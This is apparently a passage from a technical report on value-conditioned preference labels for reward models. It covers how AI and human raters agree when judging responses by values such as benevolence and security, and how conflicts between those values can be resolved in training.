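The nine models chose the option that fitted the value in only 30 percent of these tests, and all nine scored below the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and 40 examples helped no more than 5. The rate rose to 33 percent when the prompt included an instruction to go by the deeper value, and fell to 25 percent when the models reasoned first. The models did best on tradition (51 percent) and universalism (42 percent), and worse on benevolence and security.

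A low rate doesn't always indicate a mistake, since the examples support both explanations equally and the surface feature is easier to see. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, because values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly outside an experiment. The models did well in a separate test that told them which values the options stood for, so their difficulty was in working out an unstated value from examples. A rater with a rubric doesn't have to do that, because the rubric states the value.

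The result is still a reason to be careful with worked examples in a rubric. If the winning response is warmer in every example, the rater may learn to look for warmth, even with the definition right above the examples. It is easy to guard against this by including an example in which a cold response beats a warm one.

The winners in training pairs should therefore have each obvious surface feature about as often as the losers. Suppose a developer has 4,000 pairs labelled for benevolence, and the winner is longer in 2,800 of them. Keeping all 1,200 pairs with a shorter winner and a random 1,200 of the others leaves 2,400 pairs in which length does not predict the winner. Losing that many pairs is a serious problem for rare values, and balancing warmth as well would remove more. The developer could instead rewrite the responses so that each pair appears twice, once with the winner longer and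 once with the loser longer. This balances length exactly and keeps every pair, provided that the rewrites preserve the advice. There is no direct evidence that either method works for value-conditioned labels, because Ashkinaze and colleagues put their examples in a prompt and did not train any models on them.

### When 120 of 150 labels agree

Suppose an AI rater labels a few hundred pairs of responses for benevolence and security, and makes a choice under both values for 150 of them. It chooses the same response under both values in 120 of those pairs. If the two labels were unrelated and the rater chose A half the time under each value, about 75 would match, so the rater seems to be judging general quality.

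But the same response may really serve both values. A user might ask whether to let an exhausted brother drive them both home through the night. Response A suggests stopping at a motel, and Response B suggests strong coffee. A is better for the brother and safer for the user, so a perfect rater would choose it for both values. In a dataset with many pairs like this, the labels for the two values will often agree, whoever assigns them.

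Some of the other checks don't help here. Whether or not the rater is following the values, the generic label would also be A, and asking which response follows each principle less would give B.

Pairs in which benevolence and security favour different responses can show whether the rater's labels follow the value or general quality. People apply both definitions to other pairs from the same dataset until they have found 50 such pairs. The rater then labels these 50 for both values.

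If the rater reverses on 48 of the 50 pairs, it detects 96 percent of real reversals. The 30 reversals it found among the original 150 pairs then imply about 31 real ones (30 / 0.96), so about one of the 120 matching answers is wrong for one of the two values. If it reverses on only 25 of the 50, it detects half of real reversals. The same 30 then imply about 60 real ones, so about 30 of the 120 matching answers are wrong. This assumes that the rater rarely reverses when both values favour the same response, which people can check by reading the 30 pairs where it reversed.

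The 25 failures would also help the developer find the cause. If the longer response won under both values in 22 of them, the developer can swap the lengths and run those pairs again. If the labels switch to the response that is now longer, that would show that the rater is responding to length.

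## How well raters agree when a value is the criterion

An AI rater that reverses its choices when the value changes is using the rubric, but its benevolence labels may still be wrong. The only available standard for checking them is what people choose when they apply the same definition. If two people often choose differently, there is no clear standard for the AI rater to meet.

A developer needs to measure three kinds of agreement. Agreement between people shows how far the value's definition determines which response they choose. Agreement between people and an AI rater shows whether the model can replace them. Agreement between AI raters shows how much the labels depend on the choice of model, but it is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

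### Four measures and one invented table

Suppose two people label 100 preference pairs for benevolence, and each answers A, B or NA.

| First rater | Second rater: A | Second rater: B | Second rater: NA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 5 | 36 |
| NA | 4 | 5 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 26 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs with matching answers. Here it is 30 + 25 + 15, or 70 percent. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across tasks, because some answers match by chance.

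Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each rater answered A on 40 percent of the pairs. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have answered A on 16 percent of the pairs. Adding the same calculation for B and NA brings the agreement expected by chance to 34.5 percent.

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.700 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.54

The raters reached a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

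Kappa can be low even when nearly all the labels match. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs for hedonism. Both answer NA on 92 pairs, both answer A on one and both answer B on one, and on each of the other six only one of them answers NA. They agree on 94 percent of the pairs, but chance alone would produce about 90 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.38. The high agreement reflects their shared view that hedonism rarely matters in this dataset, and the low kappa reflects their disagreement about which pairs it matters for.

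Weighted kappa treats some disagreements as worse than others, which is mainly useful for scores, where 2 against 9 is a larger disagreement than 6 against 7. A common version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. If NA in the benevolence table counts as the midpoint between A and B, then A against B counts four times as much as A against NA, and weighted kappa is 0.60. This is reasonable if NA means a tie, but a rater who answers NA because benevolence is irrelevant hasn't placed the pair halfway between A and B.

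Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing labels, and categories or scores. It estimates chance from all the labels pooled, whereas kappa uses each rater's own proportions. For the benevolence table alpha is also 0.54, because the two raters gave the three answers in similar proportions.

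Many researchers who collect scores report a correlation instead. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation can overstate how well raters agree, because it is still 1 if one rater gives every text two points more than the other.

### What abstentions do to the result

The kappa of 0.54 counts NA as an answer like any other. Other treatments are just as easy to defend, and they give very different results for the same 100 pairs:

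| Treatment of abstentions | Pairs counted | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count A, B and NA as three answers | 100 | 70 | 0.54 |
| Drop every pair on which anyone abstained | 65 | 85 | 0.69 |
| Drop only the pairs on which both abstained | 85 | 65 | 0.41 |
| Compare only whether each rater abstained | 100 | 80 | 0.47 |

Dropping every pair on which either rater abstained removes 20 of the 30 disagreements, so kappa rises to 0.69. Dropping only the pairs on which both abstained removes 15 agreements and no disagreements, so kappa falls to 0.41. If a paper reports a kappa of 0.69 without mentioning abstentions, its raters could still often disagree about whether the value matters.

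Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that these two raters agree fairly well about which response is more benevolent when both see something to choose between (0.69), but less well about whether benevolence is relevant at all (0.47). A developer could respond by stating more clearly in the rubric when a value counts as relevant.

Abstentions can also disappear by accident if they are stored as "NA", because pandas and R both read that text as a missing value by default. A developer who then computes alpha will get 0.69 instead of 0.54, possibly without any warning. Storing abstentions as "ABSTAIN" prevents this.

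Excluding ties has just as large an effect on agreement with real raters. In MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots' overall quality, two people agreed on 63 percent of comparisons when ties counted as answers and on 81 percent when ties were excluded.

### Naming the value in a text

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise the value a text expresses. It used 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Twelve people labelled the texts, with two working independently on each. They had a guide with definitions and examples, and had to choose exactly one value per text.

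The two people chose the same value for 62.4 percent of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.582. With ten about equally common values, two people who guessed would agree about 10 percent of the time. If the two people had been choosing between A and B, the same 62.4 percent agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.25.

These texts were clearer than most. To build the set, Chetvergov and colleagues had two models label 43,165 candidate texts, and one of the models could also answer "none". The models gave the same value to only 34 percent of the texts. Agreement ranged from 19 percent for stimulation to 58 percent for power, with benevolence at 28 percent and security at 40 percent. For each value, the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring texts on which the models agreed, with a limit on how many could come from one source. People would probably agree less on unselected texts.

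Individual people matched the models' shared label 78.1 percent of the time (kappa 0.756), which is higher than the agreement between people. This doesn't mean the models are better judges, because an AI rater can agree with each person more than people agree with one another simply by giving labels closer to the average reading. If each person independently departs from a sensible central label on 22 percent of texts, two people will both match it on 0.781 × 0.781, or 61 percent. The actual share was 61.1 percent.

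People seem to have disagreed because of slips and personal readings scattered over the whole set, rather than because one group of texts was deeply ambiguous. With such a group, the two people would have tended to depart from the label on the same texts. By the same arithmetic, both would then have matched the label on more than 61 percent of the texts.

### Confusing a value with its neighbour

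Chetvergov and colleagues also tested 21 language models on the 1,000 texts, giving them only the names of the values. The 20 models with reliable output chose the reference value 68.3 percent of the time. In 50.9 percent of their 6,153 errors, they chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. Reshuffling each model's wrong answers, while keeping its general tendency to choose certain labels, would have produced 24.4 percent. Opposite values accounted for 6.4 percent of errors, fewer than the 10.8 percent expected. These figures don't show whether people confuse the same values.

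Some of the confusions run almost entirely one way:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The researchers read 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models labelled concern for everyone as care for particular people. In another 11, they labelled the value as security because following a rule would keep someone safe, although the text was about following the rule.

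The first of these mistakes could affect benevolence labels. Suppose a user has inherited some money. Response A suggests paying a cousin's tuition, and Response B suggests giving the money to famine relief. Under Schwartz's narrow definition of benevolence, A should get the label. A rater that counts concern for strangers as benevolence may abstain or choose B. A developer can check for this mistake by collecting pairs in which neighbouring values favour different responses, much like the reversal pairs in the previous section.

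A single-value rubric should prevent some of these errors, because the rater doesn't have to decide which of two neighbouring values is stronger. When the models wrongly named a neighbouring value first, they still listed the correct one second or third 87.5 percent of the time, so they had usually identified both. Including definitions should also help, since the models had none.

Accuracy varied widely between models. Gemma-4-26B matched the reference value on 85.9 percent of the texts and Qwen3.6-27B on 80.6 percent, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Ambiguous texts don't explain most of the errors, because the 20 models together scored only 70.6 percent on the 611 texts for which both people had confirmed the reference value.

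### Scoring how strongly a text expresses a value

When people score values instead of naming one, published agreement ranges from very low to almost perfect. The largest study, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), has the lowest figures. In it, 1,079 people in the United States rated 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter), after training on four invented posts and passing a short test. Each person rated 30 posts, for a total of 32,370 annotations, and each annotation scores all nineteen Schwartz values from 0 to 6.

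For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared two people's scores across the nineteen values. The average Spearman correlation was 0.201. In one example, someone posted that not every disability is visible. All the post's raters saw concern for equality in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

The researchers warn that this measure is extremely conservative. Most scores were 0, so a small change can reorder many values. If two people each see one value in a post but name different ones, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other seventeen are absent. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average. The form may also have added to the disagreement, because raters first judged broad groups of values and opened only the groups they considered present,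 so a single "no" set several values to 0.

Raters disagreed more about some values than others. On the scale from 0 to 6, a person's score differed from the mean of the other raters by an average of 1.62 points for caring and 1.51 for dependability, the two halves of benevolence. The average difference was 1.21 for societal security and only 0.41 for personal security. The last figure may be low simply because few posts were about personal security, since raters agree perfectly when they all give a post 0.

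GPT-4o without further training agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with one another, at 0.165. Fine-tuning on posts with high consensus raised its agreement with people to 0.294. The researchers' best model also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict their scores, and reached 0.334. Poole and Jahanbakhsh justify using an AI rater partly by citing earlier findings that model labels match the human consensus better than individual people do, but in this dataset prompting alone did not exceed the agreement between two people.

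*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) reported far higher agreement in a study of how values spread between AI agents that read one another's answers. The study used yes-or-no questions about 56 specific values and scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. Two people scored 224 of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.950. An AI judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.833 with the human scores and differed from them by 0.79 points on average.

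These answers were unusually easy to score. Each question was written to reveal a single value, and the researchers had prompted some agents to endorse or reject that value as strongly as possible. One sample prompt asks for an answer of at most 50 words from an agent that very much dislikes equality. Two people will rarely score such an answer very differently. If the weights grow with the square of the distance, a one-point difference on this scale also counts for only 1 percent of the maximum disagreement.

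Liu, Liu and Shen also measured agreement between AI judges. They scored 1,120 answers with 24 versions of the judge. The versions varied by model (two), randomness setting (three), and whether the questions and answers were original or reworded. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85. All 24 versions gave the same score to 27 percent of the answers, and most of the large differences involved negations. But nearly half of the comparisons were between versions that used the same model. The correlation between the two models, 0.86, is a better guide to what happens when a developer changes raters.

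Rakshit and colleagues had two people mark which of the ten classic values were present in a text, and kappa was 0.75. Kappa was 0.81 for the full labels, which also record whether the text encourages, discourages or neutrally discusses each value. The invented benevolence table also shows less agreement about whether a value is relevant than about the complete set of answers. The researchers' AI judge, which used GPT-4.1-mini to find the values and GPT-4.1 to label them, agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples.

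Agreement was weaker for longer advice. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's check of value expression, people scored each response they read on six values, giving 3,060 human scores to compare with those of the AI rater, GPT-4o-mini. The correlation was 0.48 overall, 0.44 for ordinary responses and 0.51 for responses prompted to follow the user's values. An AI rater with this level of agreement can detect a difference between two large groups of responses, because errors average out, but many of its individual scores will be wrong. Preference training uses individual labels, so it needs a more accurate rater.

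### Comparing two texts on a value

The human test closest to value-conditioned labelling is in *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the one of the same title about AI agents. Its database scores texts from −10 to 10 for how strongly they support or oppose a value. The scores come mostly from language models comparing two texts at a time. In one part of a study with 25 people, participants read two texts and chose the one that better expressed a stated value. Their choices matched the scores 85.3 percent of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71 if each text was equally likely to win.

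People disagreed with the evaluator mainly when the two texts had similar scores. In the results table, the scores differed by an average of 6.44 points when people agreed with the evaluator and 2.80 points when they didn't. The text beside the table gives the larger gap for the disagreements, but only the table fits the researchers' conclusion that people and the evaluator disagreed about ambiguous pairs.

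Two responses to the same prompt will often be more alike than these texts were. Kim and colleagues drew their texts from several datasets of short situations and judgments, such as a sentence about someone who wants to impress his parents at baseball. A text about achievement is easy to tell from one about something else, but two careful answers about whether to join a friend's bakery can differ much less in benevolence, so agreement with an AI rater on such pairs could be well below 85 percent. The participants' task also had no stated option to abstain.

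The same paper contains good evidence that comparisons are more reliable than direct scores. Kim and colleagues had several models score 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value. The models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48 percent of cases with direct scores, and in 29 percent with scores calculated from comparisons. Direct scores matched human labels from ValueNet on which of two texts ranked higher 77.4 percent of the time, and comparison-based scores matched them 84.2 percent of the time. Part of this improvement may come from averaging, because each comparison-based score combines several judgments.

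None of these studies directly measures how often two people, working separately, choose the same response under a value such as benevolence, which is the question that matters most for value-conditioned labels. The human evaluation in *VALUEFLOW* compares people with the evaluator and gives no figure for agreement between people. The pairwise datasets in the previous section can't provide a representative figure either, because their makers designed the pairs to have clear answers or kept only items on which the human checkers agreed.

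### Why the figures differ so much

| Raters | Task | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | Choose one of ten values | Kappa 0.58 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| People with people | Score a post on nineteen values | Spearman 0.20 | Epstein and colleagues |
| People with people | Mark a value as present or absent | Kappa 0.75 | Rakshit and colleagues |
| People with people | Score an answer on one value | Weighted kappa 0.95 | Liu, Liu and Shen |
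| People with AI | Choose one of ten values | Kappa 0.76 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| People with AI | Score a post on nineteen values | Spearman 0.17, or 0.29 after fine-tuning | Epstein and colleagues |
| People with AI | Label values in a text | Kappa about 0.62 | Rakshit and colleagues |
| People with AI | Score an answer on one value | Spearman 0.83 | Liu, Liu and Shen |
| People with AI | Score advice on six values | Correlation 0.48 | Poole and Jahanbakhsh |
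| People with AI | Choose between two texts | 85.3 percent | Kim and colleagues |
| AI with AI | Choose one of ten values, or in one model's case none | 34 percent | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| AI with AI | Score an answer on one value | Alpha 0.85 | Liu, Liu and Shen |

The numbers in the third column can't be used to rank these studies because the tasks are too different. A rater who names one of ten values has to compare all ten and can err by choosing a close second. A rater who scores one value has to decide what a 4 means, and another rater may decide differently. Comparing two responses avoids both problems because there is only one value and no scale. But when the responses are nearly equal, raters also have to agree on when to abstain.

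The selection of texts probably explains as much of the difference in agreement as the task does. The two highest figures for agreement with an AI rater on categories and scores, 0.76 and 0.83, come from texts that two models had already agreed on and from answers to questions about a single value. The posts from X were ordinary social media posts, although the researchers filtered them and looked for ones with rarer values. Most preference pairs are also ordinary text that nobody wrote to express a value.

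Length and context affect how well raters agree. A short post may leave out who the writer is talking to, so raters have to guess. Long advice can express several values in different paragraphs, and two raters may remember different ones. A short answer to a direct question has neither problem.

The 1,079 people who rated the posts agreed only weakly, even after training that included definitions, practice and a test. The very high figures come from studies with two annotators, who can develop shared habits more easily than a thousand strangers can. Those habits help produce consistent labels, but they also mean that a kappa of 0.95 between two colleagues doesn't predict how the wider public would label the same text.

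### Is judging by a value more objective?

If Buyl and colleagues are right that specific principles allow more objective judgments, two people should agree more often under a benevolence rubric than under a generic instruction. None of the studies in the table had the same people label the same pairs both ways, so the evidence is indirect.

The published agreement rates for generic preferences leave some room for improvement. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its labellers agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. The 85.3 percent in Kim and colleagues' study is higher, but it measures agreement between people and an evaluator, on texts that were probably easier to tell apart. It is also only about four points above the 81 percent agreement between people judging overall quality in MT-Bench, excluding ties.

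Raters seem to agree more when the criterion is concrete. Two members of Epstein and colleagues' team used a written guide to label 200 of the project's posts as safe or unsafe for work, with a kappa of 0.65. The same project produced a correlation of 0.201 for values. The two statistics aren't comparable, and team members may agree more than strangers do, but the researchers describe the safe-for-work task as comparatively unambiguous and the values task as subjective.

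A detailed criterion doesn't guarantee agreement. When people applied Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rubric for logical quality, weighted kappa was only 0.10 between people and 0.21 between people and the AI judge. The researchers point out that the judge agreed with people about twice as well as people agreed with one another, but this is weak evidence for the judge because both figures are so low. The human scores averaged 4 out of 5, and a high kappa is difficult to reach if most scores are close to the average. Even so, the rubric clearly didn't lead people to give the same response the same score.

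A rater's own values can also affect which values they see in a post. For eight of the nineteen values, Epstein and colleagues found that how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it. The eight included personal and societal security, achievement and both forms of power, but neither part of benevolence. Unlike a generic label, a security label is supposed to depend only on the definition and not on what the rater cares about, but this result suggests that raters still exercise some discretion.

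When raters label by a stated value, they can also disagree about whether that value is relevant. Generic labelling mostly avoids this, because people nearly always have some view about which response is better. In the invented table, 20 of the 30 disagreements are about whether benevolence is relevant. A comparison of generic and value-conditioned labels could therefore favour either one, depending on how the researcher treats abstentions.

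High agreement between raters wouldn't prove that labels are objective in the sense Buyl and colleagues intend. For example, two raters who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly. The experiments by Buyl and colleagues can't show whether labels are objective either, because the consistency of one model, GPT-4o, doesn't show that people would read the principles the same way.

The claim by Buyl and colleagues is plausible for well-defined values but untested for most values a developer might use. A small study could test it directly. Two people would label the same 200 pairs twice, some weeks apart, once for overall quality and once for benevolence, with the same right to abstain each time. The developer would then compare kappa for the two criteria, with and without the abstentions.

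### A protocol for measuring agreement

A developer who has an AI rater's labels for many values can measure agreement as follows:

1. Draw a separate sample for each value. A random sample won't do for rare values, because if a value is relevant to 1 percent of pairs, 200 random pairs will contain about two useful ones. A workable sample of 200 has 100 pairs that pass the AI rater's threshold, 50 on which it leans one way without passing, and 50 on which it abstains.
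2. Train the raters on other pairs, with the same rubric that the AI rater uses. Examples should include neighbouring values and cases that call for abstention.
3. Have at least two people label every pair separately, with A, B, TIE and NA available. Randomise the order of the responses, and hide both the AI rater's label and any generic label.
4. Publish the full table of answers for each value. Report percent agreement and kappa for all answers, for relevance alone, and for A against B where both people chose a response.
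5. Compare the AI rater with each person separately, and set the result beside the agreement between people.

The sample in the first step has a much higher proportion of relevant pairs than the dataset, so its kappa applies only to the sample. To estimate agreement for the whole dataset, the developer has to weight each of the three groups by its share of all pairs. Reporting each group's results is also useful because it shows whether people still agree with the AI rater just below the threshold.

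With the proportions in the invented table, a kappa of 0.54 from 100 pairs has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.14, which falls to about ±0.10 with 200 pairs. A difference of 0.05 in kappa between benevolence and security would therefore mean very little. Averaging the results over all values would give a more precise number, but it could hide a value on which raters hardly agree.

The last step is a warning against comparing the AI rater with the majority vote while comparing people with one another. This common shortcut favours the AI rater because a majority vote is less noisy than any one person. In Epstein and colleagues' data, an individual person had a correlation of 0.260 with the average of the others, compared with 0.201 with one other person.

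The protocol takes 26,400 labels if two people each label 200 pairs for each of 66 values. The raters of the X posts earned $15 for an hour in which they labelled 30 posts and answered some other questions. At the same hourly pay and two minutes a label, labelling for all 66 values would cost about $13,200, and for ten values about $2,000.

Someone then has to read the disagreements, because they have different causes. Some are mistakes, as when a rater overlooks the last paragraph. Others come from a gap in the definition, which the developer can fix before labelling more pairs. For example, if one rater counts a family dog as "a specific person close to the user" and the other doesn't, adding a few words to the definition will settle the question.

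Some raters still disagree after reading carefully and understanding the definition. Suppose the value is benevolence, and a user asks whether to tell their elderly mother that she is dying. Response A recommends telling her so that she can say goodbye, and Response B recommends not telling her, to spare her the fear. Both responses are meant to benefit her, and people sincerely differ about which one does. Labelling a second value wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what benevolence requires. A definition could resolve it, but only by specifying what is good for her.

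When only two raters label a pair and they disagree, the developer can't tell whether people are divided on it or one rater made a mistake. The developer can have three more people label each disputed pair. If the first two raters disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, this takes 290 labels, compared with 500 for five people on every pair. The developer should still calculate kappa from the first two raters' labels, because the extra labels cover only the disputed pairs.

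If the five people answer A three times, B once and NA once, a majority vote records A and discards the rest. Splitting the NA equally between A and B, as in the earlier procedure for AI raters, gives a soft label of 0.70 for A, which keeps the disagreement in the training data. The developer should also store each answer with an anonymous rater code. Epstein and colleagues could predict individual readings, and so improve on their consensus model, only because they had recorded who gave each score.

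## What to do when values favour different responses

Even when raters agree completely about each value, a developer may lack a label for training a reward model on overall quality. If every rater judges Response A in the bakery pair more benevolent and Response B more secure, the developer still needs to know which response should score higher overall, and neither value's definition determines that.

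### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues sort response pairs into three cases by their value-conditioned labels. A pair is a consensus if at least one value favours a response and no value favours the other. It is a conflict if at least one value favours each response, and an indifference if every value abstains. The case depends on the list of values as well as on the responses, as the bakery pair shows:

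| Values on the list | Labels | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, hedonism | A, abstention | Consensus for A |
| Benevolence, security, hedonism | A, B, abstention | Conflict |
| Hedonism | Abstention | Indifference |

The consensus in the first row comes from a single label, because abstentions are ignored. With 21 values, one label and 20 abstentions count as a consensus, just as 21 matching labels do.

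Buyl and colleagues argue that when the values agree on a response (consensus), the rater has nothing to decide. When the values favour different responses (conflict), the rater has to judge which value matters more for this request. When no value favours either response (indifference), the rater can choose for any reason, and the values can't explain the choice. Adding values to the list reduces indifference but tends to create conflicts.

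One study used GPT-4o to label response pairs from the test portions of two safety datasets by each of the 21 seed principles from Collective Constitutional AI. It covered 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of the pairs.

Conflicts may be more common outside safety data, because many of the principles applied to safety data (avoid harm, reject cruelty, don't be threatening) favour the same response. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between Schwartz values in 25 percent of the requests for personal advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for safety data, since a request can involve a tension even if both responses resolve it in the same way.

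### When a rater goes against the consensus

Buyl and colleagues call a generic label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. A rater's arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs that the rater labels against the consensus, excluding pairs on which the rater has no preference. Labelling by coin toss would give 50 percent.

| Rater | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging overall | 28.9% | 14.4% |
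| People, judging safety | not collected | 14.0% |
| People, judging helpfulness | not collected | 20.0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the human labels | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, before that training | 66.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for some of these labels. The people who judged helpfulness had instructions to consider only helpfulness, so they were following those instructions when they went against a consensus about safety. A consensus can also rest on one doubtful label from GPT-4o. Splitting the 28.9 percent by how many principles supported each consensus would help identify mistakes, because a human label that contradicts eight principles is much more likely to be wrong than one that contradicts a single principle.

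GPT-4o's own arbitrariness rate measures only its agreement with itself, because GPT-4o also supplied the principle labels, so the rate doesn't show that it judges well. If it misreads "reject cruelty" the same way both times, the misreading lowers its own rate and raises all the other rates. The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more informative because neither model supplied the labels, but both may agree with GPT-4o partly because they were trained on similar text.

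### Which value wins a conflict

Generic labels on conflicted pairs show which values a rater puts first. When two principles conflict, the supremacy of one over the other is the share of those conflicts in which the rater's generic label matches the response it favours. If benevolence and security conflict on 100 pairs and the rater picks the more benevolent response on 70, the supremacy of benevolence over security is 0.70, and the supremacy of security over benevolence is 0.30.

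Buyl and colleagues then compress these shares into one priority weight per principle. They use the formula behind chess ratings, which is also the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses:

P(principle 1 wins) = sigmoid(w1 − w2)

If benevolence beats security in 70 percent of conflicts, their weights differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose security also beats tradition in 60 of 100 conflicts, a difference of 0.41. The weights then predict that benevolence will beat tradition 78 percent of the time. If the real share is 50 percent, no set of weights can fit all three results, and the rater's priorities probably depend on the request. With 21 principles, pairs that conflict often have more influence on the fitted weights. A principle that always wins gets an infinite weight.

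These estimates are imprecise without many conflicts. With 70 wins in 100 conflicts, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, but with 7 wins in 10 it includes zero. The HH-RLHF test set has at most about 470 conflicted response pairs to cover 210 pairs of principles, and some of those principle pairs never conflicted.

When principles conflicted, the human labels in HH-RLHF agreed most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. The labels agreed least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. It is unsurprising that helpfulness ranked low, since Anthropic collected this part of the data to reduce harm.

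To compare two raters, Buyl and colleagues calculate roughly what share of principle pairs the raters rank in opposite orders. On HH-RLHF, two reward models trained on the human labels differed from the human ranking on 14 and 21 percent of pairs. GPT-4o differed on 35 percent. DeepSeek-V3 differed on 53 percent, which is no closer to the human ranking than a random order would be. When Buyl and colleagues used the reward models to train two assistants, neither assistant's ranking moved closer to the human one.

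A win doesn't prove that the principle caused the choice. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks how to convince a friend to become an atheist. In one response, the assistant asks whether the user understands how belief might be good for the friend. In the other, it asks how the user wants to persuade them. By GPT-4o's labels, balancing both sides and avoiding harm favour the first response, while helpfulness and obedience favour the second. The human rater chose the first, which counts as four wins because each of the two principles favouring it beat each of the other two, though perhaps only one principle mattered to the rater. A developer can reduce this problem by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the generic label from all the value labels.

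### Six ways to get from many labels to one

Priority weights describe how a rater has settled past conflicts. A developer who has only value-conditioned labels has to settle them some other way, and each method gives somebody's priorities the last word:

| Method | Label for the bakery pair | What it assumes | Whose priorities decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a value at random | A or B, by chance | Every value on the list counts equally | Whoever wrote the list |
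| Weighted sum | A if benevolence has more weight | Values trade off at a fixed rate | Whoever sets the weights |
| Fixed ranking | B if security ranks higher | A lower value never makes up for a higher one | Whoever sets the ranking |
| Separate reward models | A for benevolence, B for security | Someone can combine the scores sensibly later | Whoever combines them |
| User's value profile | Depends on the user | Users want advice that fits their values | The user, within the developer's list |
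| Drop conflicted pairs | None | Conflicts teach nothing useful | Nobody openly, so the model's existing habits remain |

### Random draws, weights and rankings

Constitutional AI's method is to draw a value at random. Anthropic says the model "does not look at every principle every time" but sees each one often during training. Over many pairs like the bakery one, benevolence and security would come up equally often, so the reward model would learn to score the two kinds of response about the same. A random draw is therefore in effect a weighted sum, and a list with several overlapping values for candour again gives candour extra weight. The main evidence for the method still seems to be Bai and colleagues' qualitative finding that it made their reward model more robust.

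An explicit weighted sum at least shows the weights. With 0.7 for benevolence and 0.3 for security, the bakery pair scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so A wins, and the result converts to a soft label of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) describes a close relative called loss weighting, which computes a DPO loss for each value and adds up the weighted losses. If d is A's lead over B in the score that DPO trains, the loss for the bakery pair is

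−0.7 log sigmoid(d) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−d)

This equals the loss for a soft label of 0.70, which is lowest when d is 0.85. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when d is 0, so training on the pair only pushes the model to treat the two responses alike. That may be one reason conflicts in the data hindered multi-objective training in the paper's experiments, which varied the share of conflicted pairs.

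MODPO, a variant of DPO for several objectives, takes its preference pairs from one objective and adds the other as a margin, the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses (*Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, 2026). Unlike a label, the margin reflects how much the responses differ. A slightly less secure response and a recklessly insecure one get the same security label, but their scores can differ greatly. However, each weighting of the objectives needs its own training run.

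Other methods combine gradients, the directions in which each value's loss would change the model, and look for a change that improves the model on all the values. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists such methods among the alternatives to a weighted sum. These alternatives matter because optimising one criterion can systematically make a model worse on others.

The choice of weights matters less when values are unrelated than when they are opposed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often reward models for two objectives ranked a pair of responses in the same order. On dialogue they agreed less often than chance, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. On a summarisation task they agreed about half the time, and the paper's method produced nearly identical responses whatever the weights. By Buyl and colleagues' definition, about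 half of those summary pairs would be conflicts. A high conflict rate therefore doesn't prove that two values are opposed, and it should be compared with the 50 percent expected when labels are unrelated and include no abstentions.

Under a fixed ranking, the label comes from the highest-ranked value that doesn't abstain. This suits values meant as limits. Buyl and colleagues give the legal example of torture, which the European Union prohibits absolutely, whereas free expression has to be weighed against public safety. A ranking is too rigid for ordinary values. If security ranks first, a slightly safer response beats one that would save a friendship, because the label doesn't record how much safer it is. Raising the margin threshold wouldn't fix this, because the margin measures the AI rater's certainty, not the size of the difference. The human labels in HH-RLHF don't fit a fixed ranking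 either, since every principle lost some conflicts.

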